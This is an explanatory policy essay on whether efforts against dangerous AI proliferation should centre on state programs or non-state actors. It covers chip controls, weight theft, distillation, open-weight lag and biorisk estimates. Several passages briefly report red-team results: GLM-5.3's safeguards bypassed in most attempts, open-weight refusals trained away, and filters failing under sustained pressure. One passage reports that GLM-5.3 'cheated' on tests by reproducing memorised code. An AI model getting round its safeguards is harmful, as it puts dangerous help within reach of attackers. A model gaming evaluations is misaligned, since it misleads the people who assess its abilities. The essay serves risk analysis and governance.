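# State programs or non-state actors: whom should efforts against dangerous AI proliferation be built around?

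## What do the two positions claim, and where do they disagree?

AI proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to actors who did not have them. These capabilities include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with destructive cyberattacks. Some writers also include superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments try to slow the spread through compute governance, which uses control over advanced chips, data centres and cloud services to shape who can build or run AI. Companies guard their models against theft and block dangerous requests from users. These measures all presuppose a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause a harm, with what means, by what route and for what purpose.

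Two threat models compete for the same money and attention. One centres on non-state actors, meaning people or groups who do not act for a government, such as terrorist cells, criminal gangs and lone attackers. The other centres on state programs, meaning efforts by a government, or with its funding or protection, to build or use a dangerous capability.

An AI company faces this disagreement whenever it decides how to spend its engineers' time. It could improve the safeguards that stop a novice from getting weapons advice from a chatbot, or it could protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a foreign intelligence service. The two kinds of work protect mostly against different people. A novice will rarely be able to break into the company's servers, and a spy agency that steals the weights doesn't need to trick the chatbot because it can run the model without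 the company's filters.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did some of both in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes filters that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. It also describes more than 100 security controls around the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a thief copying such a large file would stand out. The company aimed these controls primarily at sophisticated non-state actors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version then in force, listed the thieves the security had to stop: hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state programs that target Anthropic specifically. The stated reason was that such programs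 would gain little from the model, which further testing should confirm, and not that they are hard to keep out.

A company can and does revisit which adversaries it defends against. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) many times, and it replaced the whole text in February 2026. The May 2025 version exempted the company from defending against sophisticated insiders. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new text as requiring security against insider threats.

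### From a lone novice to a major power

The same 2025 policy gives a fair picture of the range of actors. The least capable is a malicious individual with an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic set one threshold at about this level, requiring the stronger protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Hacktivists, gangs and terrorist organisations have more people and money. Above them, Anthropic counted about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can exploit software flaws unknown to defenders. Groups with state backing don't fit neatly into either the state or the non-state category. Next are moderately resourced state programs with expert teams, which Anthropic used to set a higher threshold. The major powers, with their data centres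 and intelligence services, are the most capable.

Anthropic justified the novice threshold by the number of people who would gain the ability to do such damage. Its higher threshold, for states, is about whether a model would give teams that already have experts novel weapon designs or much faster work. Both thresholds concern uplift, the amount by which an AI system raises an actor's chance of causing harm above what other tools allow. But a small uplift to very many people calls for different defences from a large uplift to a few programs.

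### The case for building policy around non-state actors

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. AI is improving at coding and scientific research, and at some point this will make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen.
2. The world contains enough people who want to commit such attacks that some will try.
3. Present defences cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.
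4. Small actors cannot make advanced chips or train leading models. They depend on suppliers, and a supplier who holds a chokepoint, an input or step that few suppliers control, can stop or delay them by refusing.
5. Rival governments have a common interest in that refusal.
6. Controls on chips, weights and access should therefore be designed for small actors, against whom they work.

The first three premises summarize an argument that Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, finds common in AI safety circles and largely accepts. The fifth has support from both American and Chinese contributors to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common limits for what models may output, share information about people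 who have tried to misuse them, and set up emergency lines. Replying to him, Zheng Lefeng thinks cooperation is easier here than in military or economic affairs because both countries would restrict what third parties can get without having to restrain their own AI development. Zheng cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. It dealt mainly with states, but decades of controls on materials and exports also kept nuclear means away from non-state groups.

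For the first premise, evidence about access to AI is easier to find than evidence about harm. Chan notes that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform all but the world's best programmers. *Democratizing harm*, an older Brookings report, makes a similar point about AI-guided drones, cyberattacks and online information operations, which only well-resourced states and the groups they sponsored could mount a few years before. Cheap access does not by itself show that AI makes people more able to cause harm, since a biological weapon also requires materials, laboratory work and a means of dispersal.

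The conclusion depends mainly on the fourth premise, and critics who also fear terrorists dispute it. Toner objects that the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, and that the cost of reaching a fixed level falls steeply every year. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often be done on a gaming chip a couple of years later. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points to models such as DeepSeek's that run on local hardware, where no company can detect misuse or enforce its guardrails. These models are open-weight, so anyone may download the weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

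Toner wants governments to treat the gap between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which to improve disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and repair the cybersecurity of utilities. She still treats non-state actors, rather than states, as the adversary to plan for, but she rejects long-term denial as the main tool against them.

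### The case for building policy around state programs

This argument also has premises that its critics can accept one at a time.

1. The worst harms take money, expert teams and years of protected work, which governments can supply and gangs cannot.
2. Superintelligence raises the stakes further. A state that built and controlled it could threaten the survival of its rivals, and a state that lost control of it in a hurry would endanger everyone, itself included.
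3. No supplier can refuse a determined state. It can make or smuggle chips, train its own models, or send its intelligence service after someone else's weights.
4. Governments have territory, data centres and leaders with something to lose. Rivals can threaten them or bargain with them, which is seldom possible with a lone attacker.
5. Effort should therefore go into deterrence and treaties.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the standard evidence for the first premise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie recounts its work in the 1980s on plague strains resistant to 16 antibiotics and on a cross between smallpox and Ebola, as well as an accident in which a smallpox weapon being tested over the sea reached a fishing boat. No terrorist group has a comparable record of development. But the forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* estimates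 that a state is only about as likely to release a catastrophic pathogen deliberately as to use nuclear weapons intentionally. It attributes more than 80 per cent of the risk from state programs to accidental or unauthorised release. If that guess is roughly right, the threat of retaliation does little about the larger part of the danger, because it cannot deter accidents, though a treaty that closed the laboratories would still help.

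The third premise is too strong. Toner thinks export controls are useless for keeping eight chips out of a basement but much more realistic for limiting how many players can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier training may require. Many of those players would be governments, or companies that governments protect. Even if a supplier can't stop a major power, it may be able to delay it, or to stop a less powerful state. The non-state position depends on the opposite assumption, that chokepoints constrain small actors but not large ones.

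In the Brookings essays, Michael O'Hanlon gives another reason to put states first, one that applies even if one worries only about terrorists. He endorses Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough, because efforts to detect or deter illicit activity are likely to succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose. On this view, dealing with small actors depends on great-power relations.

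### Size of risk and tractability

Much of the debate conflates two questions: which kind of actor poses more of the risk, and against which kind a given amount of effort achieves more. The answers are independent, and dividing a budget requires both. If R is the risk from one kind of actor and t is the share of it that one more month of work would remove, that month reduces the risk by R × t.

Working on the smaller threat can reduce risk more than working on the larger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that state programs account for 80 points of risk and non-state actors for 20, and that a month of work by a company or government removes either one hundredth of the state risk or one tenth of the non-state risk. A month of work on states then removes 0.8 points, while a month on non-state actors removes 2.

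| | Effort achieves more against non-state actors | Effort achieves more against state programs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state actors carry more of the risk | Build around non-state actors: misuse safeguards, access checks, screening of DNA orders | The answers conflict. Work on states wins only if its advantage in t outweighs the difference in R |
| State programs carry more of the risk | The answers conflict. Work on non-state actors wins only if its advantage in t outweighs the difference in R | Build around states: deterrence, treaties, protection of weights from intelligence services |

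The forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* belongs in the top left cell. It assigns most of the risk to non-state actors and calls it a "nice coincidence" that measures against them may also be among the most tractable. "Coincidence" is the right word because the size of a threat doesn't make it easy to reduce.

The word "manageable" is ambiguous in the same way. People who call terrorist misuse the manageable part of the problem may mean that more work would reduce it substantially, which is a reason to do the work, or that existing controls already keep it low, which is a reason to move on to states. If past effort had cut the non-state risk in the invented example from 20 points to 2, another month of work would still remove a tenth of it, but that would now be only 0.2 points, compared with the 0.8 points the month could remove from the state risk. Calling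 non-state misuse manageable therefore doesn't show where effort should go without an estimate of how much of the risk remains and how much another month of work would reduce it.

### Holding both threat models at once

Different policies can target different adversaries. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. As Toner describes it, the paper proposes deterrence for rival states and nonproliferation for terrorists and other rogue actors. Under its form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Nonproliferation has three parts. Compute security tracks advanced chips to restrict their spread, information security protects the weights of models that could be misused, and safeguards make a model less likely to help an attacker. The paper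 explicitly says that these three measures are meant to keep catastrophic AI from malicious actors, and that keeping a lead over other great powers is a separate matter.

Their division avoids the common mistake of justifying a measure by citing one adversary while designing it to stop another. Toner suspects that many nonproliferation advocates make this mistake, talking about bioterrorists because that sounds respectable when in practice they want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models.

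Toner also considers both states and terrorists, but she matches the tools to them differently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use chip controls and chip firmware features against terrorists. Toner expects neither to work well for that purpose. She sees more promise in using export controls to limit who can train the most capable systems, and in using firmware features to verify a future agreement between the United States and China. The two sides agree on who the adversaries are but disagree about which of them chip controls can stop.

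### The facts on which the choice depends

We therefore first need to find out what chokepoints stop, which depends partly on how many suppliers they cover. A refusal by one supplier does little if another agrees. Zheng calls this "security arbitrage", and there are signs that it is already possible. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Partial coverage may still catch careless novices but leave patient ones a way around it.

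It is harder to establish who would cause the harm, because these catastrophes have not happened. The forum essay's author places most of the biological risk with non-state actors but concedes that this ranking rests on "vibes and heuristics". Past bioterrorism was rare and did little damage. This could mean that few people want mass death, or that those who want it have lacked the means. Easier access to expertise would change much only if they have lacked the means.

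There is some current evidence on whether states can be restrained, but so far it is thin. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) records that the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, judges that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Experts in the same article expect the two governments to work out how to notify each other of serious incidents, but not to agree on comprehensive AI governance. Such a line could keep an accident from becoming a war, but it would not limit what either country builds.

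## Which routes to dangerous AI are open to small groups, and which need a state?

A group can get a dangerous AI capability in five ways. It can train a model, steal the weights of an existing one, copy a model by training on its outputs, download open weights, or pay for a service that runs the model on the provider's computers. These routes depend on different suppliers, so a group that one supplier refuses can still have other routes open.

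How much a refusal matters depends on who is asking. A lone actor may have a few thousand dollars and a laptop, and a criminal group may have skilled hackers and a few million dollars. A middle-sized state has a national budget but no leading AI company, whereas a major power has several such companies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, finance and time horizon. Time horizon matters a good deal here because several of the routes get easier for anyone who can wait.

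### Training a model or stealing one

Training a leading model takes many advanced chips, which few companies make. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The paper adds that large training runs also need talented researchers, so computing power alone does not guarantee a strong model. No lone actor or gang can assemble all this. A middle-sized state might buy or rent the chips if the suppliers' governments allow it.

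Refusing a major power access to computing power delays its AI development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese developers had long rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly pushed back its releases as a result. Its competitor DeepSeek is trying to move to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

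Restricting access to chips limits general-purpose models more effectively than specialised scientific tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

Stealing a model avoids the cost of training it, though running it still takes suitable hardware. The main obstacle is the developer's security. Controls like Anthropic's in 2025 are designed to stop gangs, but not a major power's intelligence service. A lone actor would need unusual luck or a job at the company. Theft by a state can also help small groups, since whoever holds the weights can pass on copies.

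### Copying a model from its outputs

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This spares the developer much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers, but it still needs a base model and the computing power to train it. The chokepoint is the provider of the stronger model, who can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from users.

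The United States has accused Chinese developers of using this method on a large scale. In July 2026 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. The Japanese technology site @IT reports in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* that the White House then hinted at sanctions and at barring American companies from Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week.

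Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, and the public evidence is indirect. The Decoder sees some evidence of distillation in K3's uneven results. K3 did well on general tests but was much worse than leading American models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this kind, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. But K3's results could also mean that its developer put little effort into hacking skills.

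If The Decoder's explanation is right, filters on a hosted model also limit what a copy can learn. But other companies may develop the missing skill in other ways. Zhipu released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build exploits from start to finish without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has long warned about open-weight models.

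American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption to let them cooperate against theft and distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The think tank recommends granting it only to companies that also publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. That condition would make capable models easier to download, even as the exemption made theft and distillation harder.

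A small group could distill a large AI model by training a smaller one on its answers, but it gains more by waiting for a well-funded company to do this and publish the resulting model.

### Downloading a model or using a hosted one

Anyone with an internet connection can download open weights. The largest models do not fit on a home computer, and @IT considers K3 impractical to run locally, but they can run on a rented server. Any company with servers can also host an open-weight model and sell access to it.

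The running costs are low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compares open and closed models. One long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 completed a serious hacking task with about $1,000 of computing.

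A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train it to stop refusing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well GLM-5.2 resists prompts designed to trick it, but warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it scores on such tests. The developer cannot monitor or recall the copies, so it can control access only by deciding whether to publish the model.

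The provider of a hosted service can update its filters, watch for misuse and cut off customers. How well this works depends on the provider. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but none of these techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Better filters can still fail when a user keeps trying. In tests by the security startup Gray Swan, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. A careful provider will therefore stop many novices, but a patient group can keep trying or choose a less careful provider.

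The table applies this to a group that wants the best model it can get today through each route. Its entries are judgements, and those on theft and middle-sized states have the least evidence.

| Route | What it requires | Chokepoint | Lone actor | Criminal group | Middle-sized state | Major power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | A huge cluster of advanced chips, data, an expert team | Sale and rental of chips | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped or long delayed without the suppliers' consent | Delayed |
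| Steal weights | A way into the developer's systems, hardware to run the model | The developer's security | Mostly stopped, except for insiders | Mostly stopped by the best-protected developers | Uncertain | Not reliably stopped |
| Copy by distillation | Many outputs of a stronger model, a base model, chips for training | The provider's account checks and detection | Limited to small or narrow copies | Limited to small or narrow copies | Delayed | Delayed |
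| Download open weights | An internet connection, own or rented hardware | The decision to publish, and nothing afterwards | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Use a hosted service | An account and a little money | Filters, monitoring and bans | Often stopped by careful providers | Delayed | Delayed | Has its own models |

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Even a "stopped" entry in the table describes only a single moment, while a policy has to work for years. Toner therefore separates two aims that nonproliferation policies tend to mix. A frontier target covers the most capable systems of the day, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target covers any system that reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid.

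Limiting how many actors can train the largest models remains feasible as long as those models need enormous clusters. Keeping weapons advice from terrorists gets harder over time, because the level of AI capability needed to give that advice is fixed and becomes cheaper to reach.

Toner illustrates the consequence with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons, in which a bomb needs less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, governments would only need to watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

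Suppliers may not be able to stop small actors by refusing to sell to them. Chip controls can limit who trains the largest models, but not who later runs older ones, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A terrorist also needs only a model good enough for the attack he has in mind.

The two aims coincide for a while after a dangerous ability first appears. Only the largest developers have it then, so a government that oversees them also oversees the ability. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. Pilz and colleagues point out that it can be shorter than it looks, because developers without rigorous tests may discover what a model can do only after the public has it.

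### Large developers also gain from efficiency

It would be a mistake to conclude that cheaper AI brings small and large actors level. Pilz and colleagues show why with a simple model. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) computing operations, where *f*ₕ depends on the price of hardware. Those operations give a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ depends on how efficient the training methods are. Together they give the performance that a sum of money can buy:

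*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As chips and methods improve, a given level of performance costs less (the "access effect") and a given sum buys more performance (the "performance effect"). Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual each keep their yearly spending constant, with the large company spending the most and the individual the least. The large company reaches a dangerous ability first, then the smaller company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company can build something considerably better. In reality the large company's lead may grow even faster, because the largest investors have also increased their spending faster than everyone else.

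This gives a reply to Toner's argument. The leading developers will have better models by the time a dangerous ability reaches small actors, and defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses first. Toner accepts that this works to some extent in some cases. But Pilz and colleagues also describe conditions where it fails. On tasks where performance has a ceiling, the leaders stop improving and others catch up. In some fields, attack may be inherently easier than defence. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

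The reply is more useful for states than for terrorists. Rival states care about relative strength, so a lead that survives falling costs is worth defending with chip controls. The harm a terrorist can do depends more on what his own model lets him do and how well his victims have prepared. A better model in a company's data centre does not protect people until someone uses it to patch their software or stock their hospitals.

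### How fast the price of a capability falls

To illustrate the access effect, suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and a criminal group can spend $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the group has to wait ln(100) / ln(*r*) years to afford it. The rates in the table are assumptions.

| Fall in cost per year | Wait until the capability costs $1 million | Cost after four months |
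|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | $69 million |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | $55 million |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | $26 million |

A lone actor with $10,000 would have to wait twice as long as the group.

Two older cases lie near the slow end of this range. According to Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a little under four-fold a year. The company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, or about three-fold a year.

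Training costs may be falling faster than that, judging by data from the research institute Epoch AI, though the data count computing operations rather than dollars. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's general capability index after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released about six months earlier, scored 147 after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 86 times as many. But Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, and one unusually wasteful training run can distort such a comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored slightly higher than K2.5, took about 11 times as many operations as K2.5. And if a developer trains on the outputs of a competitor's model, its own costs exclude most of what the competitor spent to develop that model.

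### How far open weights lag behind

Pilz and colleagues first assume that each actor can use only the models it trains itself. They then drop this assumption, which matters a lot for small groups because someone else may publish an equivalent model long before they could afford to train one. Their wait then depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since the start of the year. Its earlier estimate was three months. In July AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as the best models from four months earlier, but on longer simulated attacks it matched a model from almost seven months earlier.

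Newer figures fall in much the same range. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, up from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For cyber tasks alone, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. These studies use different tests, so the difference between AISI's range and Barry's does not show that the cyber gap has widened.

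The gap may widen soon. Tom's Hardware forecasts that Chinese models will fall up to nine months behind if limits on chip rentals and new defences against distillation continue to slow them down. K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag does not yet support this forecast.

The real lag may be longer than the measured one. Raschka notes that companies may have private models that reached a given score before any public model did. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months would then really be nearly eight. AISI's measurement may slightly overstate the lag, because its testers did not try every technique that could have improved the open models' results.

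An average lag in months can also hide a weakness at the hardest tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests done before Moonshot published the model's weights. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20. On a 32-step simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, with no active defenders, and that rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

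GLM-5.3 has since got further. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 simulated attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. But in separate tests of its skill at finding software flaws, the model had used code memorised in training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it may do less well on software it has never seen.

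Even with a lag of eight or nine months, a group that waits for open weights gets a capability sooner than one that waits for training costs to fall to $1 million, which would take more than a year even at the fastest price decline in the illustrative example. After four months, training would still cost between $26 million and $69 million, while an equivalent open-weight model would be free to download.

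### What remains of the chokepoint argument

Small actors lack the chips, money and expertise to train the newest models. Good security keeps most of them from stealing one, and a careful provider can deny many of them help with doing harm. These barriers help for as long as a new ability exists only in closed models, which currently seems to be several months.

Access restrictions do not keep small actors from capabilities that are already months old. A company that refuses a suspicious customer today cannot prevent another company from publishing a comparable model next spring. Small actors can then use that model even if hardware does not get much cheaper, because the publisher has already paid for the training.

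The few developers near the frontier could still lengthen the wait considerably if they stopped releasing weights. A group with $1 million would then have to wait for training costs to fall, which takes one to four years in the example. Some developers have become less open for their own reasons. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model closed after years of publishing its Llama models, and Moonshot attached stricter terms to K3 than to its predecessor, @IT reports.

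Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, however, and @IT adds that Beijing supports Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. The models terrorists can download therefore depend partly on companies that the Chinese government funds, and American suppliers and regulators cannot make that government's decisions.

American chip controls affect small groups indirectly. If the controls slow Chinese developers, they also delay the open-weight models that small groups everywhere rely on. So a policy aimed at a rival state may, for some months, hold terrorists back more than any attempt to deny them chips would, but it doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

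## Who is more likely to cause a biological catastrophe with AI's help?

Someone who has downloaded a capable model still needs a reason to kill on a large scale and the skill to act on the model's advice. The forum essay that places most biological risk with non-state actors is signed ASB, apparently Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who also described the Soviet program to 80,000 Hours. He considers catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity and divides the risk among three kinds of actor.

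| Who causes the catastrophe | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state attackers | 80% | 65–95% |
| State weapons programs | 15% | 5–25% |
| Well-intentioned scientists, by accident | 5% | 1–10% |

Snyder-Beattie warns readers not to take these numbers too literally. He also sets aside AI systems that act on their own, which he thinks might matter more than all three.

The figures are shares of a total that he does not estimate. They would be the same whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe were one in a hundred or one in a million. If every government closed its weapons program, the terrorists' share would rise even though terrorists were no more dangerous than before.

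He puts scientists last because he thinks a pathogen able to kill so many people would take deliberate effort to design. The one exception he knows of is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which some researchers hoped to create for legitimate purposes. He believes recent efforts have made this much less likely, and he reserves the 5 per cent for similar dangers nobody has noticed yet.

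State programs have mostly preferred weapons that do not spread from person to person, and a contagious weapon might infect the attacker's own population. Snyder-Beattie finds this only mildly reassuring, since the Soviet Union worked on contagious agents anyway. But he attributes more than 80 per cent of the state risk to accidents and unauthorised releases, which leaves fewer than 3 of the 15 points for a government that starts a pandemic on purpose. By his estimates, deliberate state attacks are a smaller danger than mistakes by well-meaning scientists.

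His 80 per cent for non-state actors is based largely on a forecast of how much easier AI will make an attack, rather than on their past success. He attributes their poor record mainly to the limits of the technology available to terrorists. He believes that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they could, and that AI may make biological weapons much more accessible.

### The record of state programs and terrorists

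The think-tank report *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (CNAS, 2024) calls the Soviet bioweapons program "shockingly large". A large program can fail many times and carry on. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) explain in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that living organisms behave unpredictably at every stage of a weapon's development, so people learn to work with them through long trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues consider this skill a greater barrier than obtaining materials. A government can employ people for years while they acquire it, without the risk of its own police raiding the laboratory.

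CNAS considers large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, though the US State Department has concerns about the potential capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. AI might make states more willing to use these weapons if it enabled them to make the effects more precise. CNAS calls that prospect speculative and is more immediately concerned about AI tools that could help non-state actors acquire biological agents.

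Even well-funded terrorists have struggled to build weapons of mass destruction, as the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen recounts in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars. Its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed 13 people, or 14 according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet it produced only crude chemical weapons.

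These cases show that money and scientists do not guarantee a working weapon. They are weaker evidence about pandemics, because a contagious disease, unlike a chemical, can spread well beyond the people a badly executed attack reaches. Snyder-Beattie's own examples of bioterrorism, the contamination of a salad bar with salmonella and an attack with a weakened vaccine strain of anthrax, came nowhere near the kind of catastrophe he is worried about.

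The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, are harder to classify. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, was solely responsible. One could count him as a lone attacker, since he acted without his government's approval, or count the attack as an unauthorised release from a state facility, since he had a state employee's training and secure laboratories. Snyder-Beattie's figures depend on how such cases are classified. The classification also matters for policy, because checks on laboratory staff might have stopped Ivins, but a chatbot's filters could not have.

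Ivins was a rare exception among trained biologists. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science each year, as Transformer points out, and almost none of them attack anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skill doesn't necessarily make a person want to use it. This counts against the idea that only a lack of knowledge protects us. It does not refute Snyder-Beattie, though, because the people who want mass death may be a tiny minority who seldom finish a doctorate.

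Terrorists also choose among weapons. In 2016, a gunman inspired by the Islamic State but not trained by any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, nearly ten times as many as a leading bioweapons researcher had killed with anthrax. As long as guns are easier to get and more reliable than biological weapons, even people who want to kill many others have little reason to try the latter. Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel, citing interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, that the group's members have used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. AI could lead terrorists to choose biological weapons by making them more reliable, but so far it seems to have helped them with methods they already knew.

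The public record may omit some attempts. Jeff Alstott, a former US National Security Council official, told Congress in 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which non-state actors tried to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how close those attempts came to succeeding.

Lentzos and colleagues argue that if biological weapons were easy to develop, more states and more terrorist groups would have got satisfactory results. No deliberate use of disease has had a major impact on a conflict. States have historically had a clear advantage in developing these weapons, but neither states nor non-state actors have caused a catastrophe, so the historical record can't be used to calculate either's chance of causing one.

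### Expected events and their severity

A simple formula separates the things on which people disagree:

*expected events a year = number of actors × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds*

An accident involves no attempt, so the estimate for state programs can use a single yearly chance of release instead of separate chances of trying and succeeding. To illustrate with invented numbers, five state programs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a release in a given year, would produce 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 expected events a year, or one every 20 years. Two hundred non-state groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of trying in a given year and a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries, would produce 200 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century.

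By this measure, states are then five times as dangerous as the groups, but that depends on the groups' assumed success rate of 0.1 per cent. The groups make ten attempts a year between them, so a success rate above 0.5 per cent would make them more dangerous than states. With everything else unchanged, a rate of about 2.7 per cent would reproduce Snyder-Beattie's ratio of 80 to 15. Few people could say from intuition whether 0.1 or 2.7 per cent is closer to the true rate.

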